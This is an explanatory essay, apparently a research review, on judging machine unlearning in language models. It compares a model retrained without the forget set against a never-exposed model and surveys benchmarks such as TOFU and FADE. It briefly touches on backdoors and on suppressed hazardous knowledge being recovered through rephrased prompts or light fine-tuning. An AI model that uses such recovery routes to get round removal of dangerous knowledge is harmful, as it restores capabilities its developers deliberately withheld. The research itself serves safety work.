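# Is a model retrained without the data the right standard for removing knowledge from language models?

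## How forgetting came to be judged against a retrained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned in training. Computer scientists first worked on it so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. Many now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In both cases, they usually judge whether the removal has worked by comparing the changed model with one trained from scratch without the data in question.

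A language model starts as a very large array of random numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developers assemble a training corpus, typically a large part of the public web along with books and computer code, and train the model to predict each next fragment of text. After every small batch of examples, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. No document has its own place in the weights, because each contributes to a long series of small shifts, and every later shift starts from the weights that the earlier ones produced.

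Deleting a person's data is awkward once models have been trained on it. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Deleting a participant's record from the database at best keeps it out of future models. It doesn't change the existing ones, which the record may have influenced considerably, since information about particular training examples can be extracted from models trained in the standard way (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020, *Descent-to-Delete*).

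The sure remedy is to replace the model with one trained without the patient's record. The *forget set* consists of the training documents whose effect someone wants to remove, here the patient's record. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data. A *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set, by the same procedure as the original. The patient's record played no part in its training, so nothing in the model can derive from that record. But training a large model can take weeks, and another removal request may arrive the next day. Early researchers on unlearning therefore looked for faster ways to get the same result.

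### From one retrained system to many possible ones

In 2015, Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* and set a test for it. Privacy was only one of their reasons for wanting systems to forget. An attacker might have slipped polluted examples into a malware detector's training data, or someone borrowing a laptop might have skewed its owner's recommendations, as happened to a member of their lab who kept getting news about a quiz show after lending his to a friend. They judged forgetting by *completeness*, meaning how closely the altered system agrees with one retrained from scratch, and measured it as the percentage of test inputs on which both give the same prediction. The predictions don't have to be correct, so a mistake that both systems make counts as agreement.

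For simple learning algorithms, arithmetic could produce exactly the same model as retraining. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, uses the number of malicious programs with a certain feature divided by the total number of malicious programs. To forget one malicious program with that feature, the operator subtracts one from each count and divides again. On Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

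Neural networks cannot be reduced to a few sums, and their training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so training twice on the same corpus with different seeds produces two somewhat different models. Retraining therefore doesn't provide a single model for the altered model to match. Cao and Yang accepted a match with any model that retraining could have produced. This standard is lenient, because a procedure could pass even if it always produced the same very unlikely model.

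Ginart and colleagues closed this gap by comparing everything that retraining might produce with everything that the deletion procedure might produce. Write $D$ for the training data, $A$ for the training algorithm with its randomness, and $A(D)$ for the model that comes out. Let $D_{-i}$ be the data without record $i$, and let $R_A$ be the deletion operation, which takes in the data, the existing model and the number of the record. The operation counts as deletion if, for every dataset and every record,

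$$R_A(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D_{-i})$$

where $=_d$ means equality in distribution. Someone who ran both sides a great many times, with fresh seeds, would get each possible model equally often from either. This is *exact unlearning*. A single altered model beside a single retrained one cannot settle the matter, any more than one throw of each can show that two dice carry the same weighting.

Retraining passes this test by construction, so Ginart and colleagues saw deletion as a purely computational problem. They found fast deletion methods for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups, with an average speed-up of more than a hundredfold. They also distinguished deletion from privacy. A program that prints its entire dataset could satisfy the definition, provided that after a deletion it prints the dataset without the deleted record. Exact unlearning therefore guarantees that what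 a model knows or reveals doesn't depend on the deleted record, but it doesn't otherwise limit what the model can know or reveal.

### The (ε, δ) definition

Equality in distribution is rarely attainable for large models, and most work settles for something close to it. Neel and colleagues, whose paper later authors usually date to its conference publication in 2021, took their measure of closeness from differential privacy, a framework that limits how far any one person's record can change an algorithm's output. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the definition in a simplified form. Let $F$ be the forget set, so that $D \setminus F$ is the retain set, and let $U$ be an unlearning algorithm that receives the original model, the forget set and the data. Then $U$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget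 set and every collection $M$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in M] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in M] + \delta$$

The expression $\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in M]$ is the probability that retraining yields a model in the set $M$, and $\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in M]$ is the same probability for unlearning. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between them through the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 1 at ε = 0 and about 1.105 at ε = 0.1. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare outcomes that exceed this limit. Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and retraining yields a model in $M$ 20% of the time. Unlearning must then yield a model in $M$ between roughly 17% and 23% of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

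Both inequalities are necessary. Ginart and colleagues had sketched a relaxed version with only one, but noted that it allowed retraining to produce some models that the deletion operation never would. An observer who saw one of these models would know it had been retrained from scratch.

The proofs by Neel and colleagues hold for convex problems, roughly those whose error surface has a single basin. For these problems, a few corrective training steps followed by a calibrated amount of random noise are enough. Training a language model is not a convex problem, and for language models the definition has served mostly as a statement of the goal. Even checking it is hard, because estimating the two distributions requires many retrainings. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer can sometimes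 reach the same final weights from data that exclude the forget set. This is possible because each training step averages over a batch of examples, and a different batch can produce practically the same change in the weights. The developer could then leave the model untouched and claim to have unlearned the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only which procedure a developer ran, and cannot use the final weights to establish that a document is absent.

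This is a serious objection to certifying a model by inspecting it, but a weaker objection to using the retrained model as a goal. Later authors have kept that goal while loosening the comparison. For instance, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) allows the distance to be measured between weights or between behaviours, such as the responses to a given range of prompts, and requires only that the baseline remain retraining on the retain set.

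### Why it suits a deletion request

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, lets people request the erasure of their personal data when, for example, they withdraw consent, according to *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025). A patient whose record was used to train a model can ask for that record to be erased, but she has no claim over what medicine knows about her disease. A model that still diagnoses the disease correctly from thousands of other patients' records does her no wrong. The question is whether the model retains anything because of her record. Answering it requires knowing what the model would have been like without that record, and retraining without it provides that comparison.

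Copyright disputes are much the same. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles, can list those articles. Yoon and colleagues extend the reasoning to skills. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without authorization and must now remove them. Even if the model then fails on the questions in that collection, it may still have a broader mathematical ability that the solutions helped create. The model is allowed to keep this ability only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

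Comparison with a retrained model also catches removal that goes too far. If the diagnostic model did noticeably worse on the withdrawn patient than on strangers with similar histories, that would suggest her record had once been in the training data. Cao and Yang wanted the system to match a retrained one so that nobody feeding it inputs could discover that the deleted data had ever been part of it.

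### From documents to subjects

With language models, "unlearning" came to cover much more. Triantafillou and colleagues list the removal of toxic language, backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data), artistic styles, the Harry Potter books, and knowledge that could help in developing biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Someone who wants this last kind of removal names a subject without listing documents, and when a model is trained on much of the web, nobody knows which texts taught it what.

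Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They report that when the target is a person, a book or a capability, researchers usually get around this by collecting related texts and treating them as the forget set. On paper, a request about a subject then becomes a request about documents, so the old definition applies unchanged. But the collection is only a sample of what has been written on the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues add that it may include texts the model never trained on, and leaving those out of a retraining would change nothing.

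Unlike a medical record, a subject has no fixed boundary, so a developer must also choose what it includes. Yoon and colleagues observe that a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a wide range of chemistry as well. They would reserve the term "unlearning" for deleting a specified forget set, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept.

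The formal goal has changed little. Ren and colleagues define the ideal result as the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set, and the task as getting as close to it as possible. They infer that the altered model should provide as little information about the forgotten data as it can. This does not follow, because a perfect match would provide as much information as the retrained model does, which may be well above the minimum. Qiu and colleagues concede that retraining a large language model for comparison is generally infeasible, and they restate the goal as a model that no longer memorizes content from the forget set and preserves everything else. Their wording no longer mentions the retrained model, although they present the new goal as an extrapolation from the old one.

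In *KUDA* the mismatch is plain to see. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, propose a method for removing knowledge from language models, dangerous knowledge included, and they fault earlier methods for changing a model's responses while the knowledge stays in its parameters. Their method locates the layers that appear to store the target knowledge and pushes the model's internal activations on that material away from their original state, within a constraint that protects other knowledge. They test it on MUSE, a benchmark that includes a retrained model, and on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge, and they report near-complete removal with a loss of 3.1% in general usefulness on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP. Yet their statement of the problem comes to this:

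$$p_{\text{altered}}(y \mid x) \approx p_{\text{retrained}}(y \mid x)$$

Under this formula, for every input $x$ and response $y$ in the training data, the altered model should give that response with about the same probability as a model retrained on the retain set. Fang and colleagues call this retrained model the "golden baseline". They call the data to remove "forgetting knowledge" or "forgetting set", as though the two meant the same thing. It is unclear how to apply the formula to WMDP. Yoon and colleagues point out that lowering a model's score on that test does not correspond to deleting any well-defined part of the training data, and without a defined forget set there is no retain set to retrain on.

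A patient who withdraws from a study wants the model to be as it would have been without her data. Someone who fears a biological attack wants to know what an attacker could learn from the model, whatever the source of the information. Can comparison with a retrained model show both of them whether the removal has worked? If not, what should developers who want to remove a dangerous subject compare their models with?

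## Why a retrained model can still know the subject

Retraining a model without the forget set removes only knowledge that can't be learned from the remaining documents. If a fact appears in hundreds of textbooks, the model can still learn it after a few are removed, whereas it would lose a fact that appeared only in one obscure report. Retraining is enough for a deletion request, but it may achieve very little when the goal is to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject.

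### What one document contributes

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formula for how much a model depends on a single training example to get that same example right. He had classifiers in mind, which assign a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. Let $x_i$ be the input in example $i$, $y_i$ its label, and $f$ a model that comes out of training. With $A$, $D$ and $D_{-i}$ as before, the *memorization score* is

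$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D_{-i})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the example its label. The second is the same probability for a model trained without the example. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the score with a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", but a model trained without it has no other photograph to learn that answer from, so the score is high. A correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat scores close to zero, because a model can learn the label from the other cats in the data. Feldman regards a label as memorized once the score passes some fixed value, and gives 0.5 as an example.

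Feldman wanted to explain why accurate models memorize anything at all. Most large collections contain many kinds of example that each appear very rarely (a long tail). A collection of bird photographs, for instance, may have only one picture of a certain species seen from a certain angle. One picture isn't enough for a learning algorithm to determine whether similar ones will follow or the picture is an anomaly, so the algorithm does better on new data if it memorizes both sorts. He works through a case of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common, and so on). About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them falls roughly 7 percentage points short of the best attainable accuracy. But when a kind has plenty of examples, memorizing any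 one of them adds nothing.

Triantafillou and colleagues note that later work has extended the score to language models. If Feldman's argument also applies to these models, a model depends on a particular document for an obscure fact but hardly at all for a well-known one.

A document can also affect how a model handles other material. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, call this *cross-influence*. In the form that Triantafillou and colleagues use, the cross-influence of example $i$ on a different example $j$ is

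$$\mathrm{xinf}(A, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D_{-i})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

This score differs from the memorization score only in testing whether the model gets $j$ right, while training still includes or omits $i$. The original formula by Kulynych and colleagues is slightly different. Instead of omitting example $i$, it replaces it with one drawn at random from the same population to keep the dataset the same size, and it allows any score between 0 and 1 rather than just right or wrong.

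Triantafillou and colleagues apply both ideas to a forget set as a whole, calling its effect on its own examples "self-influence", and describe three outcomes of retraining without it. If self-influence and cross-influence are both low, nothing changes, which would probably be the case for a tenth encyclopedia's article on photosynthesis. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model fails on the forget set but does as well as before on everything else. This might happen if the forget set were the only page that gave someone's telephone number. If both are high, the model fails on the forget set and also gets worse at other things, which could happen if the forget set held the only good explanation of a widely useful technique. They don't discuss a forget set with low self-influence and high cross-influence, presumably because a model rarely learns much from text it could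 have predicted anyway.

They illustrate the idea with a picture of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. The remaining training data has several other circles but fewer stars, so the retrained model still gets the circles right but gets the star wrong.

### Leaving out the forget set, or the whole subject

Someone who wanted the model to lose its grasp of circles would be disappointed with this result. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore define two goals. They write $S$ for the forget set, which appeared as $F$ in the definitions above, and $S^{\text{full}}$ for all the examples in the training data that show the concept or behaviour in question. *Untraining* aims at $A(D \setminus S)$, the retrained model. *Unlearning*, in their sense, aims at

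$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

where ≈ means that the two sides are indistinguishable in distribution. They deliberately leave open how to measure this, and the (ε, δ) definition would be one way. The right-hand side describes a *never-exposed model*, one trained without any example of the target subject, whether or not the example was in the forget set.

The algorithm on the left still receives only $S$. Triantafillou and colleagues compare this with learning, where an algorithm gets a limited sample and has to do well on examples outside it. An unlearning algorithm likewise has to remove the whole subject the sample comes from, including the influence of documents that nobody identified. This is difficult, and methods built for untraining have failed badly in experiments where researchers identified only part of the unwanted data. If $S$ contains every example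 of the subject, untraining and unlearning have the same goal.

Whether a result counts as a failure can depend on the developer's goal. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that some popular methods stop a model from producing a target sentence but leave it able to produce paraphrases. That may be acceptable if the goal is to untrain the sentence, but it is plainly inadequate if the goal is to remove the knowledge in it.

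### A fact in forty documents

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two goals can differ. Suppose that 40 documents in a training corpus state a fact about a virus. A developer who wants to remove the fact finds three of the documents and uses them as the forget set. An examiner then asks models trained on different versions of the corpus a four-option question about the fact.

| Documents stating the fact in the training data | Chance of a correct answer (invented) |
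|---|---|
| All 40 (original model) | 0.92 |
| 37 (retrained model) | 0.90 |
| None (never-exposed model) | 0.35 |
| No model, random guessing | 0.25 |

The bottom figure is the *chance level*, the score expected from random guessing. If the retrained model is the standard, a developer who did nothing would be off by only 0.02 on this question, while one who brought the model down to 0.35 would be off by 0.55, even though the lower score is much closer to what anyone worried about the virus would want. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point more generally. If a forget set contains only examples with very low memorization scores, the right way to untrain it is to leave the model unchanged, but unlearning the subject would require a large change.

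Standard privacy tests could miss the problem. A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a given document was in a model's training data. The attack might find no trace of the three documents, so the model would pass as never trained on them, even though it still answers the question from the other 37.

The effect of removing the three documents is also a poor predictor of the effect of removing all 40. Removing the three makes a difference of 0.02, or about 0.007 each, and at that rate removing all 40 would make a difference of about 0.27. The actual difference in the example is 0.57, because removing any one document has little effect only while the others are still there.

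Experiments with small classifiers have found something similar. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) deleted growing shares of an unwanted category from a dataset and retrained on the remainder each time. In a collection of online comments, the category was comments containing any of five common profanities, which made up 8.6% of the training data. A classifier trained on everything caught about 88% of the toxic comments in this category. When they deleted comments at random, they had to remove 95% of the category to reduce that to around 70%. With photographs of cats, they had to delete 80% of the cats at random to halve the classifier's accuracy. These classifiers are far simpler than language models and the categories are broad, so the percentages won't transfer. But the results come from actual retraining, and they show that a model can lose most of the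 examples of something and still recognize it.

Models trained with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record, show the gap between untraining and unlearning especially clearly. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the strength of the privacy guarantee limits every example's memorization score, when the score is measured by swapping that example for another. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that untraining a single example from such a model requires no change, since the model already satisfies the (ε, δ) definition. The model may still know the subject, even though no single example could have affected it much. Feldman cites classifiers of handwritten digits that reached 98% accuracy with differentially private training and 99.2% without it.

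The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that when δ is zero, the simplest case, a limit of ε for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records. If ε is 0.1, removing one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. For three documents the factor is about 1.35, and for 40 it is $e^{4}$, or about 55, which rules out very little. So a model could learn something from 40 documents together that it could not learn from any one of them, and the guarantee would still hold. Kulynych and colleagues warn of a similar gap in privacy. A person's sensitive details can appear in various forms across many web pages, and a guarantee that covers each document separately does not cover the person.

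### Four reasons why knowledge remains

In the invented example, the retrained model is 0.65 above the chance level, and at least four different things could account for this.

The most obvious reason is *missed documents*. The developer found three texts on the virus but overlooked others that contain the same information, perhaps because they were in another language or used an older name for the virus. Yoon and colleagues mention duplicates, paraphrases and independent sources as reasons a retrained model may still give the answer someone wanted deleted.

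Knowledge of the subject can also survive in *mentions inside other documents*. A history of an epidemic, a patent or a newspaper report may contain the fact in a single sentence and otherwise have nothing to do with the subject. A developer who deletes whole documents must either leave that sentence in or lose the rest of the document. Scattered fragments can be enough for a model to know the subject. Allouah and colleagues point to evidence that language models can reproduce a passage word for word after it has been removed from the training data, purely because other texts overlap with it.

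Even if the corpus never states a fact, a model may infer it from related knowledge. A model that has learned how closely related viruses behave can make a good guess about the one removed from its data. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". If a model is supposed to forget this, should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Anyone who knows that the tower is in Paris could infer the forgotten fact from that statement.

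Finally, *flaws in the test* can raise the score of a model with no knowledge of the subject. A model can pick out the correct option from the wording alone if the other three options use an impossible unit of measurement, or if the correct option is always the longest and most carefully worded.

These explanations call for different responses. Better searching finds more of the missed documents, and removing sentences rather than whole documents would deal with many of the passing mentions. Inference is harder to prevent, because the developer would have to remove related knowledge that other users need. A flawed question only needs rewriting, and the extra points a model scores on it are of no use to an attacker. The never-exposed model's score of 0.35 is therefore ambiguous. If the 0.10 above chance comes from careless wording, the model doesn't know the fact. If it comes from inference,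 an attacker could benefit from the same inference.

Triantafillou and colleagues say that their definition applies only where removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful model to compare with. Their counterexample is edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image, which a model may learn from many different training examples with no natural set to leave out. Dangerous subjects probably include both kinds of knowledge. A developer could in principle list the documents that contain the published properties of a particular virus. But the ability to work out why an experiment failed draws on most of biology and a good deal of ordinary reasoning, so it's hard to say which documents to leave out when retraining.

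### What the altered model should match

Yoon and colleagues use the retrained model as the standard for unlearning, even though they know it may still have the knowledge. They consider two objections to this standard. A retrained model may invent plausible but false answers because it has lost the evidence for the true ones. It may also still answer questions about the forget set because the retain set contains the same information. They agree that both happen but consider them irrelevant to whether the forget set's influence has been removed. If the retain set contains the information, a correctly altered model should be able to answer from that authorized data. Whether the model should decline to answer anyway is a separate question of policy.

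This is a good answer when someone has asked for the deletion of particular documents. But it depends on the distinction between authorized and unauthorized data, which has no bearing on danger. The other 37 documents about the virus may all be lawfully obtained and licensed, and an attacker can learn exactly the same things from them as from the deleted three. Yoon and colleagues go further, saying that unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference model has. By that rule, lowering the score in the example much below 0.90 would be a mistake. They don't recommend the rule for dangerous knowledge, because they would call its removal something else, such as suppression or alignment, and test it differently. This effectively concedes that the retrained model is not the right standard for removing dangerous knowledge.

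Much of what Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues disagree about is therefore terminology, which doesn't affect what a developer should measure. Both groups hold that matching a model retrained without the forget set need not remove the subject, and both complain that researchers judge one task by the tests for the other, but they use the word "unlearning" for opposite tasks. Yoon and colleagues could accept "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" as a compromise, provided that each label came with its own standard of comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues reject a similar pair, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether such names describe the developer's input or the result. Deleting a few documents may leave a model unchanged or remove an entire concept.

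Researchers disagree about whether the training data can settle what it means to remove a subject. Triantafillou and colleagues think they often can, since there is a fact about what the model would have been like without any examples of the subject. Yoon and colleagues regard removal as a policy decision, because someone has to choose how far the subject extends and the data don't determine this. The invented example gives their objection some support. Suppose many of the 37 remaining documents mention the fact only in passing. If these count as examples of the subject, the never-exposed model scores 0.35. If only documents *about* the virus count, the passing mentions stay in the corpus, and the score could be much nearer 0.90. Two developers who drew the boundary differently would therefore aim for different never-exposed models. Triantafillou and colleagues partly accept this when they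 say that a forget set, unless it is complete, doesn't by itself determine the concept it represents. For example, a forget set of three papers on one virus could represent that virus or virology as a whole.

Despite this objection, the never-exposed model can still serve as the standard. Once a developer has decided what belongs to the subject, $S^{\text{full}}$ is a definite set of documents, and the definition that Yoon and colleagues prefer applies unchanged. The model should then be like one trained without those documents. Finding all of them is difficult in practice, and the edge-detection problem remains for abilities that no particular set of documents accounts for.

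Allouah and colleagues avoid naming a single model to match. They describe text, images or other data by probability distributions, with $p_1$ for the unwanted domain and $p_2$ for what the developer wants to keep. The developer looks for edited data with a distribution $p$ such that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ measures how much worse $p$ predicts examples from $q$ than $q$ itself does, and it is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The edited data must be at least α from the unwanted domain and at most ε from the wanted one. This ε is unrelated to the one in the (ε, δ) definition.

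The two requirements can conflict. Allouah and colleagues work out the exact trade-off for bell curves of equal width. Write $K$ for the divergence of the wanted data from the unwanted data, $\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$. Whenever α is at least $K$, the smallest possible ε satisfies

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon} = \sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K}$$

If the curves have a variance of 1 and are centred on 0 for the unwanted data and 2 for the wanted data, $K$ is 2. Deleting everything unwanted makes $p$ equal to $p_2$, which gives α = 2 and ε = 0. Moving the centre of $p$ to 3 raises α to 4.5 but also raises ε to 0.5. The definition differs in substance from that of Triantafillou and colleagues, who would go no further than the never-exposed model, the equivalent of training on $p_2$ alone. Allouah and colleagues allow a developer to go further, with a worse fit to the wanted data, or to stop short and leave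 some of the unwanted data in place.

The final version of *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* focuses on deleting only part of a domain's data. It reports that a small subset of examples often carries most of a domain's statistical influence, so choosing which examples to delete can save effort. With the cat photographs, deleting the 50% that were most typical of cats and least like the other images halved the accuracy. Random deletion had to remove 80% of the cats to achieve the same result.

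Whether this would protect anyone from a dangerous subject is doubtful. A low average influence across a domain is compatible with a single surviving document that teaches the model one rare and important fact, and Feldman's argument implies that models are especially likely to memorize such documents. There is also a gap between how far the data have moved and what a model trained on them knows. Allouah and colleagues prove that the best predictor $h$ for the edited data must do worse on the unwanted domain than $h_1$, the best predictor for that domain:

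$$L(h; p_1) - L(h_1; p_1) \ge \alpha - \delta_1$$

$L$ is the average error, measured by how improbable the correct answers are under the predictor, and $\delta_1$ is the divergence between the inputs alone. If the unwanted domain differs mainly in its questions, as a technical field with its own vocabulary might, $\delta_1$ can account for nearly all of α, and the loss of knowledge that the proof guarantees is then close to zero. The follow-up *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) extends the definition using hypothesis testing, but it is still about which examples to remove from a dataset.

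A fourth view is that the developer should decide what a model may say and check that it complies. Yoon and colleagues grant that it is often enough for a model not to answer when the only aim is to control outputs. A policy on outputs requires no forget set and no retraining. It forbids the answer whether the model would have got it from a missed document, a passing mention or inference. In the invented example, the developer might want a refusal every time, or a score no better than 0.25. A developer who considers 0.35 too risky disagrees in substance, not just in terminology, with one who is satisfied once the model matches a never-exposed one.

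A policy on outputs has a serious weakness when the model's weights are public or someone may steal them. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model can pass a test on one set of prompts and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little further. This is *suppression*, a change in a model's outputs that leaves the knowledge recoverable from its weights. A model that scores 0.25 on the question about the virus, and 0.90 after brief further training on harmless text, could satisfy the policy as long as nobody retrained it. A never-exposed model scores higher before any further training, at 0.35, but nobody can recover the 40 documents from it because it was never trained on them.

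## Benchmarks that compare with a model never shown the material

Training a model without any exposure to a subject is rarely practical when people discuss that subject all over the web. Most benchmarks therefore use material that an existing model cannot have been trained on. Researchers train one copy of the model on all of this material and another on everything except the forget set, which is the part to be unlearned. They then apply unlearning to the first copy and test whether it behaves like the second.

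### Invented authors

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Early attempts were too uniform, with most authors born in the 1970s and most book titles containing words such as "echoes" or "whispers". A model might guess such details from its earlier training, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance.

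The researchers taught two existing models about the fictional authors by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards. Since the authors don't exist, the initial 0.36 presumably comes from repeating words in the question and making ordinary guesses.

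The forget set consists of the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Maini and colleagues create a *reference model* by fine-tuning the same base model on data about the remaining authors only. Repeating just this last stage of training is enough here because the base model contained no information about any of the authors.

To compare the two models, they calculate a *truth ratio* for every question in the forget set:

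$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$ are wrong answers with similar wording. For an author of historical fiction, a wrong answer might say that she writes romance. $|a|$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in an answer, and the exponents correct for length because each additional token lowers the answer's probability. If the wrong answers average 0.1 after this correction and the correct one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A model without the relevant knowledge should give them about equal probability, so its ratio should be near 1. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording used in training.

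A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' ratios. Let $F_{\text{alt}}(r)$ and $F_{\text{ref}}(r)$ be the shares of questions on which the altered and reference models have a ratio of $r$ or less. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

$$D = \sup_r \left| F_{\text{alt}}(r) - F_{\text{ref}}(r) \right|$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call it *forget quality* and treat a high value as good forgetting. When they compared a model fine-tuned on all the authors with one that had never seen 20 of them, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. It was 0.90 for two models trained and tested on the same authors.

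A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with fewer questions. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of about 0.10 brings the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. With the 40 questions about two authors, the gap has to be about 0.30. Even so, none of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 reached a p-value of 0.05 on the two-author task. Some did well on the larger forget sets, but only by making the model produce gibberish. Later that year, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task.

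### Comparing the whole range of answers

The truth ratio depends on the probabilities of a few fixed answers, and these can change while the model retains the facts. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the forget-set answers less likely. On the two-author task, gradient ascent raised the logarithm of the p-value from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still repeated word for word that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. A p-value of about 0.00001 would still fail the test, but a ranking of methods by forget quality would have shown a large improvement.

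Their alternative, FADE, has each model generate answers and measures how probable the other model finds them. For a prompt $c$ and a generated answer $x$,

$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{alt}}(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{alt}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{alt}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}\right]$$

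This is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and it has no upper limit. Because training involves chance, Cho and colleagues also compare reference models trained with different random seeds, and treat the result as the lowest value that unlearning could reasonably reach.

A model never shown material about the authors still answers questions about them. When asked what one author's father did for a living, three such reference models gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" with probabilities of roughly 15%, 41% and 18%. They agreed less on "a professional videographer", at roughly 30%, 6% and 0.2%. All five unlearning methods made both answers practically impossible. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives", and another method produced refusals that the reference models would almost never give.

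None of the five methods brought the model nearly as close to the reference as two reference models are to each other. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the reference the longer it ran, and so did gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set. DPO and NPO, two methods based on ranking preferred answers, levelled off well short of the reference. The fifth method, IHL, had nearly perfect forget quality on the 20-author task but was still far from the reference on FADE.

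The result was even clearer for image generators. Cho and colleagues tried to remove the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh with four methods (EDiff, ESD, SalUn and SHS). For all three painters, every method left the model further from a reference model never trained on that painter than it had been before unlearning. For Van Gogh, the estimated distance was 108 before unlearning and between 149 and 328 afterwards, while two reference models differed by only about 2. EDiff and ESD still scored 98% to 100% on the usual test, which only checks whether a classifier recognizes the style. Reference models prompted for a painter they had never seen produced a consistent but wrong style, while models treated with EDiff or ESD produced pictures with hardly any style.

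Removing an answer can move a model further from the reference, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model can respond to a question in only three ways.

| Model | True answer | Plausible wrong guess | Refusal | FADE from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 7.4 |
| After unlearning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 8.8 |

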